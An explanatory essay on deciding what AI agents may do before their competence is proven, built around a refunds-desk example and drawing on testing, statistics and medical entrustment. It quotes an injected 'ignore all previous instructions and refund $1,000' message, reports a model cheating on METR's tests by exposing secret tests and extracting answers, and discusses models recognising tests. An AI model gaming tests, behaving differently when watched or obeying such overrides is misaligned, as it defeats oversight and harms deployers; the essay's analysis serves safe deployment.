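# Deciding What AI Agents May Do When Their Competence Is Unproven and People Hold the Same Roles

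## What does it mean to permit an AI agent to act?

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software and tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. For example, a system that looks up a shop order, works out that the returns policy covers it and issues a refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. Organisations now use agents to send messages, change records, move money and run code, often in jobs that people also hold. Permitting an agent to act means authorising it to perform certain acts in a certain setting, either alone or subject to a person's review. Organisations often have to set these permissions before they know how reliably the agent will perform.

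Some definitions of "AI agent" are broader than others. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes how ExxonMobil governs its agents, includes any autonomous or semi-autonomous computer system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and acts towards goals. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes only systems in which a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text) controls the course of the work, which rules out simple chatbots and programs that only sort messages by mood. The narrower definition shows more clearly why it is difficult to decide what to permit, because a model now chooses the next step, which a programmer used to fix in advance.

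### An agent on the refunds desk

An AI agent might work beside human clerks at a company's refunds desk. It could read customer records, draft replies, issue a $50 refund or close an account. The clerks already do all four, so their roles overlap with the agent's.

Some mistakes on this desk do much more harm than others. A clerk can rewrite a poor draft in a minute, if a clerk reads it. A wrong refund costs the company up to $50, and the agent may repeat the error on every similar case. Closing the wrong account can cut a customer off from orders and store credit. Even reading a record carries some risk, because an agent that opens the wrong one may copy one customer's address into a letter to another. Shajari (2026) notes in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that informational actions should not be authorised automatically, because they can disclose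 data or consume resources.

A language model by itself produces only text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "harness" for the software that runs the control loop and executes the tools. The harness turns some of the model's text into acts. When a customer writes in, the harness sends the model its standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. Some tools only fetch information, such as the status of an order. Others change something outside the model by sending an email, updating a record or starting a refund.

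The model's output may then contain a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the refund tool with an order number and the amount 50. No money moves until the harness reads the call and passes it to the payment system, together with the credentials that identify the agent there. The payment system then makes the transfer. The harness adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model produces its next output. OpenAI describes this loop as running until the model replies without a tool call, an error occurs, or the number of turns reaches a cap.

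Permission takes practical effect between the tool call and its execution, when the company's software can carry out the call, refuse it or hold it for a clerk. A written instruction never to refund more than $50 works earlier, by changing what the model is likely to produce, and the model may fail to follow it. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce any firm limit.

Three parties influence what the agent does. The developer builds the model or the agent product, though one firm may train the model while another builds it into refunds software. The deployer, here the company with the refunds desk, uses the agent in its own operations. The user, who may be a clerk or a customer, gives the agent requests.

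A user's request is not permission for an AI agent to act. OpenAI illustrates its safeguards with a message that tells an agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender's account, a refund that only the company can authorise.

A company that buys a finished AI agent still has to decide what the agent may do. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, launched in January 2026, applies to every organisation that deploys them there, whether it builds its own or uses a third party's, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Cybersecurity authorities from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom distinguished more roles in a joint guide published in May 2026, which addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents, as A&O Shearman (2026) reports in *CISA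 and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

### Reach, competence, permission and independence

Discussions of agents often fail to distinguish between what an agent can technically access, what it does competently, what its deployer permits it to do, and how independently it may do it. On the refunds desk, the differences are easy to see.

Suppose the agent's refund tool connects to the clerks' payment system, which accepts refunds of up to $2,000, but the company's rule limits the agent to $50. A $2,000 refund is then within the agent's reach but outside its permission, and if the written rule is the only safeguard, one bad tool call can send the money. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, and "permissions"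 for its authorisation to use them. In their example, a system may have enough technical access to a social media site to read posts but lack permission to publish. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case the permission has no effect until someone connects the system to the site.

The vocabulary is not settled. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines an agent's "action space" as what it can reach, including its permissions, its tools and the systems it can communicate with. That definition fits a system whose permissions are all technically enforced, but it obscures cases like the $2,000 refund, where the rule and the agent's access don't match.

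Competence is how reliably an agent performs a given kind of act in the setting where it will work. This is a stricter standard than capability, which Stix and colleagues define as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources. They add that its ability in realistic conditions may be very different. An agent on the refunds desk that closes the wrong account whenever two customers share a name is not competent to close accounts, even if it has a working account-closure tool and the company's permission to use it.

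The opposite case, ability without permission, is common in ordinary organisations. Zheng and colleagues point to employees who could do a task alone but must still ask first, and they report two ExxonMobil systems that follow the same principle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole repair by itself, but a person supervises it and approves the consequential steps, because refilling missing data without supervision can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company only lets it advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

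These cases show that a large company separates the two things in live operations. They are weaker evidence that the separation reduces harm, since Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating their framework to future work. Their capability ratings are also based on the kinds of work a system can do, such as planning or combining several tools, not on how often it gets the work wrong. The refunds desk could learn from a high rating that the agent can process a claim from start to finish, but not whether it sends one refund in ten or one in a thousand to the wrong person.

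Independence is the easiest of the four to mistake for permission. Suppose two copies of the refunds agent have the same tools, skill and $50 limit, but one sends each refund as soon as it has prepared it, while the other waits for a clerk to press a button. Both may perform the same kind of act. They differ only in autonomy level, which is how far an agent may proceed without a person's involvement. Several schemes grade autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels, from the user as operator to the user as observer. Singapore's framework lists an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data as separate things to limit, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*.

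Companies rarely spell all this out for their human staff because, Shajari argues, access rights are only one part of what restrains a clerk. Much of the remaining restraint comes from professional judgement, supervision, procedure and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation, so a clerk who could technically refund $2,000 will often stop and ask because the case looks odd. Some of these restraints carry over to software, as when a second signature becomes a required approval. Others have no straightforward equivalent, since an agent has no career to protect and a company cannot assume the agent will notice an exceptional case and hold back. Copying a clerk's access rights to an agent therefore grants the access without most of the restraints that made it acceptable. The argument is conceptual and does not show that agents misuse access more often than clerks do, but it explains why an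 agent's permissions need to be written down in more detail than a colleague's.

### An older account of the same distinction

The distinction is older than language models. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) compares the actions that are possible, achievable, permitted and obligatory for an agent. It covers systems whose independence people can adjust during operation, and in which either the person or the machine may take the next step.

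At the refunds desk, the comparison helps find mismatches between what the agent can do and what it is permitted to do. Closing an account is possible because the company's systems include that operation, but it is achievable for the agent only if the agent has the tool and can complete the task. If the agent can achieve something it isn't permitted to do, the company depends on a barrier or the agent's restraint to prevent it. Permission to do something the agent can't achieve has no effect, though that may change when someone adds a tool.

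Obligations cover what an agent must do, which permissions alone leave out. For example, the company may require the agent to pass every suspected fraud to a clerk. An agent that never exceeds its permissions can still fail in that duty by declining the refund without telling the clerk. Duties can also conflict with the other categories. If the company requires a reply to every complaint within a day but gives the agent no means of sending one, the set-up is at fault, and improving the model won't fix it. In a current design, Shajari lists obligations, permissions, limits and approvals as separate parts of an agent's authority.

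The four categories do not by themselves show how well an agent acts. An agent with a working refund tool can issue a refund whether or not the customer is owed one, so a deployer still has to consider competence separately.

### Ways of permitting less than everything

Permission can be partial, and three terms describe the usual ways of limiting it. Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs, and Stix and colleagues recommend it for agents' permissions. On the refunds desk, an agent would have no access to the refund tool while answering a question about delivery times.

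A reversible act is one whose effects the deployer can fully undo at acceptable cost. Zheng and colleagues warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. They contrast a coding agent that saves changes to a repository, which preserves the earlier versions, with an agent that controls an industrial chemical process. Reversibility also varies at the refunds desk, where a draft reply is reversible until someone sends it. Recovering a $50 refund from a customer who has already spent it could easily cost more than $50 in clerks' time, even though the refund looks reversible in the accounts.

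Supervised permission lets an agent perform an act only if a person reviews it before it takes effect. OpenAI advises this general kind of human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders, issuing large refunds and making payments, until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

### What "unverified" covers

An agent's competence is unverified when nobody has sound evidence of its error rate in the setting where it will work. The error rate is the share of its acts of one kind that are wrong. The agent may already make fewer mistakes than the clerks, but the company cannot reliably tell.

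A new model is unverified, but an agent with a long record can also become unverified again. Shajari lists changes to the model, prompt, tools, configuration, stored memory and learned skills among the events that may undo an earlier judgement. Shajari also distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to the present situation. Suppose the refunds agent spent six months drafting replies with few errors, and the company now connects it to the payment system. Its record is still valid but does not apply to refunds, because the agent has never issued one.

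An agent's setting can change while the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions even if the model, strategy and credentials are unchanged. Similarly, a product recall might bring the refunds desk thousands of claims unlike any in the test set. Shajari tested the proposed authorisation system only in simulated trading, but the distinction between valid and applicable evidence does not depend on that trial.

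Work on robots reaches a similar position. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that a robot's record in a controlled industrial site should not count towards permission to work in a care institution, and that a record in an institution should not count towards permission in a private home. It also describes capability as invariant and authorisation as dependent on context. The claim that capability is invariant is in tension with the proposed rule, because if a robot performed equally well everywhere, its record in one setting could count in another. Competence, in the sense of reliability on the job, also varies with the setting. For example, a refunds agent that handles lost parcels well may handle disputed subscriptions badly.

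Some agents have been tested only by their makers. Eide and Holt complain that robot manufacturers publish curated demonstrations and that hospitals deploy machines whose operating limits they cannot check for themselves. They want independent bodies to do the evaluation. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and it recommends a certification scheme produced by their own company, Wybe Labs, so they have an interest in the remedy. Their complaint holds regardless of that interest. A developer may test the refunds agent honestly but still use tidy sample cases, another shop's returns policy and no customers trying to cheat. An outside certificate can help because, like the self-driving car's licence described in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), it signals that someone has evaluated the agent against established standards. How much it helps the refunds desk depends on how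 closely those standards resemble the desk's own cases.

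## How much can be known about an agent's competence before it is put to work?

A pre-deployment test scores an agent on a set of tasks before it does real work. For the refunds desk, the company might run the agent on 300 of last year's claims, in a copy of the payment system that moves no money, and compare its decisions with the correct ones. The test would give a fair estimate of how often the agent gets ordinary claims wrong. It would reveal much less about rare mistakes or unfamiliar claims, and the estimate might not hold after a change to the agent's software.

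### One model, two scores

A test score depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that sets tests for AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The scoring compares a model's moves with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games Astra solved.

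Both headline runs used the same model and games. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second harness used features OpenAI had built for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The runs also used different amounts of reasoning, but that explains little of the gap. With the second harness, the model still scored 98.6% at the same maximum setting and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

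OpenAI had already seen a similar jump with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI sells the interface that offers these settings, so it had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra are consistent with it.

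Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

The most useful score for a deployer is from the set-up closest to its own. If the company buys Astra but builds refunds software that drops the model's earlier reasoning, it may get a much weaker agent than the one that scored 99.9%. Tools also affect the score. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness where it could run code, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The tasks are also limited. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize accepts that they don't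 represent the complexity of the real world, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence that an agent can apply a returns policy.

### What an average leaves out

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses results as time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. To find it, METR times people on a set of software tasks and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Both horizons describe how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

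The two horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). Its 80% horizon was much shorter, at over three hours according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* and four according to commentator Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Cutting the failure rate from one in two to one in five therefore meant giving the model tasks at most a quarter as long. Even that lower failure rate would be a serious problem at a refunds desk if each failure sent a payment to the wrong person.

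METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of the work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Real failures aren't spread so evenly, so the 14-minute figure is only an illustration.

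The published horizons are also imprecise. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's best estimate for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AI. A company could therefore be wrong to assume that its agent is safer on three-minute jobs than on 20-minute ones.

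Running each task several times also shows that an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of those tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A newer model shows the same problem at a higher level. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own. The model got every other question wrong at least once, so its average across all attempts could have been anything from 62.5% to 92.5%. An average of 90% would look good, even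 though the model would still have got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

The pattern of an agent's errors matters to a deployer, as well as the average error rate. Suppose two refunds agents each get 90% of claims right. One always fails on claims that involve gift cards, so the company can send those to a clerk. The other fails unpredictably on claims of every kind, so no rule can pick out the claims it will get wrong. Running each claim twice and comparing the answers may expose some of the second agent's errors, but it will miss the first agent's, because that agent gives the same wrong answer each time.

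### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the refunds agent completes *n* independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* unless *n* is very small.

Sixty trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 5%. Supporting "below 1%" takes about 300 error-free trials, and "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000. One error among 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The agent's true error rate may well be lower than the bound, but the trials can't establish that.

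The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work to come. Running 30 old claims ten times each gives 300 results but far fewer than 300 independent trials, because an agent that succeeds once on a task will often succeed on it every time, as METR's GPT-5 figures suggest. A sample of easy claims from a quiet month can produce an impressive run of successes without testing the cases that would cause trouble in December.

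Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. The table combines this calculation with the 3/*n* rule to show the success rate on a longer task that error-free trials of a single step can support.

| Clean trials of one step | Upper bound on error per step | Supported success rate, 20 steps | Supported success rate, 50 steps |
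|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 37% | 8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 82% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98% | 95% |

These figures are based on the assumption that any error ruins the task and that errors are independent. An agent that notices a failed payment and tries again will do better than the figures suggest. It may do worse if it misreads the customer's name at the first step, because every later step depends on that name. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that simple errors can compound in this way when nobody intervenes. Testing agents on complete tasks removes the need to guess how the steps interact, but these tests take longer to run and check.

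Rare, severe errors are the hardest to rule out. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to do this, and a fatal crash along the way would increase the distance required.

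Software trials cost much less than road tests of cars. To show that its agent closes the wrong account less than once in 100,000 attempts, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a wrong closure, which it could perhaps simulate in a few days. Those trials would count as independent evidence only if the simulator produced the odd cases that cause wrong closures, such as a married couple who share a name, an address and a card, and whoever builds the simulator has to think of those cases first. Trials can show that an agent is good enough to draft replies, where an error rate of 1% might be tolerable, but for account closures the company needs some other protection, such as making closures reversible or not giving the agent the tool.

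### How closely do the tests resemble the job?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. A refunds clerk's work is messier. The customer may leave out the order number, the policy may not cover the case, and two experienced clerks may disagree about the right outcome. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when scoring included the overall quality of the work as well as whether it passed automatic checks.

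Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Their success also varied widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
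|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

An organisation that based a single permission for "research work" on the average would be too strict about monitoring and too generous about code. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved, so the rise since March may not be due to better models alone.

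Naam estimates from such company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far less than the three or four hours that Mythos Preview managed on METR's tasks. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the project, while an employee who knows it well would finish the same task sooner. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for vague or impossible requests. The exact ratio is doubtful, but only a very large correction would make the two sets of figures agree.

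*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None, not even the two that ranked highest on its general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual work, so the result doesn't carry over to refunds. But a company with a refunds desk could use the same method by having its experienced clerks grade the agent's work as they would a new colleague's.

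*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, finds that the capabilities it tracks are getting harder to measure. The new set of tasks includes longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. One task asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work that calls for judgement therefore remains a weak point for the models, and testing it takes a lot of human effort because somebody has to read the answers.

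An outside evaluation can also cover less than a deployer might assume. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks to test whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, which concern how well its behaviour matches what people intend. A deployer who reads that an independent body has evaluated a model still has to find out what the evaluation covered.

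### When an agent games or recognises the test

A test result can mislead even when the tasks are realistic, because a model may cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed details of the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts, and The Decoder reports that METR considered neither figure reliable.

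A refunds test could go wrong in a similar way. If the company scores the agent by how many complaints it closes, the agent can score well by closing them without answering them. Checking a sample of the refunds and replies would catch this.

Test recognition is a separate problem. It occurs when a model behaves differently because features of the task distinguish the test from real use. Test data often has such features. For example, the customers may all have invented names, the amounts may be round numbers, and nobody may write back after a refund. If the agent is more careful in the test than with real customers, the test will understate its error rate, and more trials of the same kind will make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

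Good behaviour in a test is therefore ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this implied that evaluators would also notice more serious problems. It added that it might worry more if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. A deployer can reduce the risk by testing the agent on real past claims, with their original spelling mistakes and missing details. It can't remove the risk altogether, because a test must differ from live work at least in that no customer receives any money.

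### How much help does the agent need?

Most tests measure an agent working alone, but many companies will first use it alongside a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an assisted evaluation, which measures the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate.

The refunds desk could require the agent to get 95% of claims right and begin by letting it handle a batch alone. Suppose it gets 82% right. In the second round, a clerk approves or rejects the agent's consequential steps, and accuracy rises to 91%. In the third, the clerk also answers the agent's questions about unclear parts of the policy, and accuracy reaches 96%. The company records what the clerk did in each round and assigns the agent the level at which it first passed, which here is the third of the framework's five autonomy levels, with the user as a consultant. If the agent had failed the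 third round, the clerk would have shared the work in a fourth and, if it failed again, directed the work in a fifth.

Five rounds can be expensive, so the proposal lets evaluators start at the level of involvement they expect the agent to need, then try less if it passes and more if it fails. In simulations, another AI agent can take the clerk's place.

This answers a more practical question than a solo test, because the company learns what kind of help to provide. But it is only a sketch, without results from a real agent, and it has the same difficulties as ordinary testing. The 96% is an average, so a few wrongly closed accounts could go unnoticed among many correct refunds. It also depends partly on the clerk. A clerk who knows about the evaluation and has ten claims to check may catch errors they would miss among 200 on a busy afternoon, so a fair trial would give the clerk a normal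 workload.

An evaluation result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or working environment changed. A new tool that can alter a database, for instance, creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. Minor updates could go through a faster review.

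Frequent updates make it hard to keep test results current. A METR time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's public page lists several recent models without a result. If the refunds desk can collect and check 30 suitable claims a week, it needs ten weeks to reach 300. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra within about ten weeks of ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra. A newer model may do better on average but worse on gift cards. The company can keep its 300 claims and run them again after each change, adding evidence from the agent's daily work once it is in use. But the old claims become much less useful if the developer has used them to improve the agent, because good results may then show only that the agent can handle those particular claims.

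## Should an agent ever be given permission before it has shown competence?

The best evidence of an agent's competence comes from the work it is meant to do, but it can't do that work without permission. If the company with the refunds desk requires proof from real refunds before it lets the agent handle any, the agent will never start. A strict rule of "no permission before proven competence" shuts out every new agent, including competent ones.

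Requiring an agent to show competence before it gets permission is circular only if permission is all or nothing. A company can settle for evidence from simulations, let the agent act under review, or start it on tasks where mistakes do little harm. It can also refuse permission and keep the work for people.

### Ways out of the circle

Simulation carries the least risk. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of medical agents, describes systems that rehearse on simulated patients and in virtual hospitals. It adds that these settings have limited realism, so the results only partly carry over to real care. Simulation can screen out weak agents, but a company that relies on it alone still grants an agent its first live permission without proof that it is competent in live work.

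Letting an agent work under supervision produces evidence of how it handles real cases. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether it is time to license medical AI. *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains how a licence could work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to match or beat the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for that setting and a defined range of work, renewable every year or two. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but still need a clinician to prescribe.

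It is simpler to start with tasks where errors do little harm. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, sorts uses of AI into green, yellow and red zones. Drafting patient leaflets and summarising charts for a clinician are green. Diagnostic suggestions are yellow and require local validation and mandatory human review. Diagnosing or prescribing autonomously is red, to be avoided without formal evidence and governance. Even the green uses get ordinary professional review, which is partly why their errors do little harm.

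Refusing permission makes sense for some acts. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, would not let AI decide on a student's admission, grades or progression without human review. They also call blanket restriction an error, because it treats uncertainty as a reason for institutional paralysis. A company that refuses an agent altogether may be rejecting one that is better than its clerks, a loss that no incident log will record and the company will never discover.

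Even strict positions allow some early permission. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) says that "autonomy must not be granted in advance". Yet in its scheme, an AI assistant starts by checking the output of a fixed, rule-based program against the patient's circumstances and flagging suspicious cases. The assistant may therefore advise from the start, but it may take a more active role only after there is enough evidence that it is reliable.

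### How hospitals entrust work to trainees

Hospitals face the same problem with every junior doctor, because they must allow unsupervised work before they can see how the doctor handles it. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education, proposed basing this decision on entrustable professional activities. These are units of work, such as a lumbar puncture in a child, that a trainee may do unsupervised after showing enough competence. Supervisors judge how much supervision the trainee needs for each activity, instead of only grading general qualities such as communication.

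The usual scale has five levels, which translate roughly to the refunds desk:

| Level | What the trainee may do | Rough equivalent for a refunds agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | Reads claims but sends nothing |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Prepares refunds that a clerk checks before payment |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor available within minutes | Sends refunds while a clerk is on call |
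| 4 | Act without supervision and report afterwards | Sends refunds that clerks read about the next day |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | Reviews other agents' refunds |

A trainee at level 2 is allowed to perform the whole activity on a real patient before proving they can do it independently. The supervisor in the room limits the harm from a mistake, but ten Cate (2016) acknowledges in *Entrustment as Assessment* that these decisions accept risks to patients.

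He also distinguishes entrustment from a test score. Entrusting someone with a task means recognising their ability and giving them the right and the duty to use it. That decision depends on their integrity, reliability and humility as well as their ability, and humility includes knowing one's limits and asking for help. A refunds test that counts only correct decisions would reveal little about whether the agent stops and asks when a claim makes no sense.

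The right level of oversight also depends on the case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making* gives the example of a supervisor who might be content to hear a student's account after the student takes a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough, but might want closer oversight if the patient were a 49-year-old man with chest pain. Permission to take any history would therefore be too broad, and permission for an agent to issue any refund may be too broad for the same reason.

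Medicine doesn't supply a pass mark for entrusting a trainee with a task. *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, which tests a checklist for observing trainees, identifies no gold standard for that decision, and its own checklist doesn't produce a clear threshold between levels of entrustment. A company can copy medicine's practice of granting permission by activity and by degree, but it will have to decide for itself how much evidence to require.

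### Where the comparison with trainees fails

Patil and colleagues apply entrustment to AI but warn that an AI system, unlike a trainee, does not learn from a supervisor's corrections or remain morally accountable for the outcome. They also argue that it may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model.

Their claim about learning is too strong for some designs. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an agent that stores each correction and retrieves it in later cases, without changing the underlying model. The agent advances separately in each skill, from observing to drafting, then to producing work that a person approves, and finally to acting alone.

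One of Weber and Taneja's conditions for promotion copies the trainee model too closely. It requires the share of outputs that need correction to be lower than it was three batches earlier. This is reasonable for a learner, but an agent that never needed correcting could not meet it, because its rate could not fall. Their pilot compares the quality of written answers on 40 to 60 prompts per set-up, with another AI model as the judge, so it doesn't test promotion.

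Hospitals also give trainees independence because trainees need practice at carrying responsibility. That reason mostly does not apply to an agent. A clerk who properly checks an agent's refunds before payment can learn as much about its accuracy as if the agent had sent them alone.

Copies of an agent can all make the same mistake at once, which trainees are much less likely to do. Suppose each of 20 clerks independently has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule on gift cards. On average one clerk will get it wrong, and there will rarely be more than three. Now suppose 20 copies of an agent have the same 5% chance, but all read the rule the same way. The average is still one, but 19 times in 20 none of them misreads the rule, and one time in 20 they all do. Shared behaviour also has an advantage, because a trial of one copy provides evidence about all of them.

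Supervision from a distance is less useful when an agent works quickly. A doctor who is minutes away can often reach a trainee in time. But an agent that sends a refund every six seconds sends 300 during a clerk's half-hour lunch break, and at a 10% error rate about 30 of them are wrong.

An agent has no career to lose, so the threat of punishment has to fall on someone else. Under the licensing proposal, as summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted licences and higher-risk work, while developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy.

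Companies hire people before seeing them do the job, relying on qualifications, references and a probation period. A person who passes an exam on the returns policy can probably also cope with a misspelt name or a missing order number. That inference is weaker for a model, which may pass exam questions and still fail on local rules, ambiguous accounts or incomplete information, as Patil and colleagues point out. An agent's probation therefore has to test abilities that an employer would take for granted in a person.

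### What a supervised trial is worth

A supervised trial costs money and delays any savings. It is worth running if the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the result instead of before, exceeds those costs.

Suppose the company thinks its refunds agent is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 10%. A correct refund saves $5 of clerks' time and a wrong one costs $100. If the error rate is *p*, the average value of a refund in dollars is 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 5 − 105*p*. This is a gain of $3.95 at 1% and a loss of $5.50 at 10%. These average to a loss of about $0.78, so if the company had to decide now, it should not let the agent work unsupervised.

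The company could instead spend $500 on a trial in which a clerk reviews 100 refunds before payment. If the clerk finds four errors or fewer, the agent handles the next 10,000 refunds alone; otherwise, the company drops the agent.

| True error rate | Average value of an act | Chance of passing the trial | Value of 10,000 later acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$3.95 | 99.7% | +$39,500 |
| 10% | −$5.50 | 2.4% | −$55,000 |

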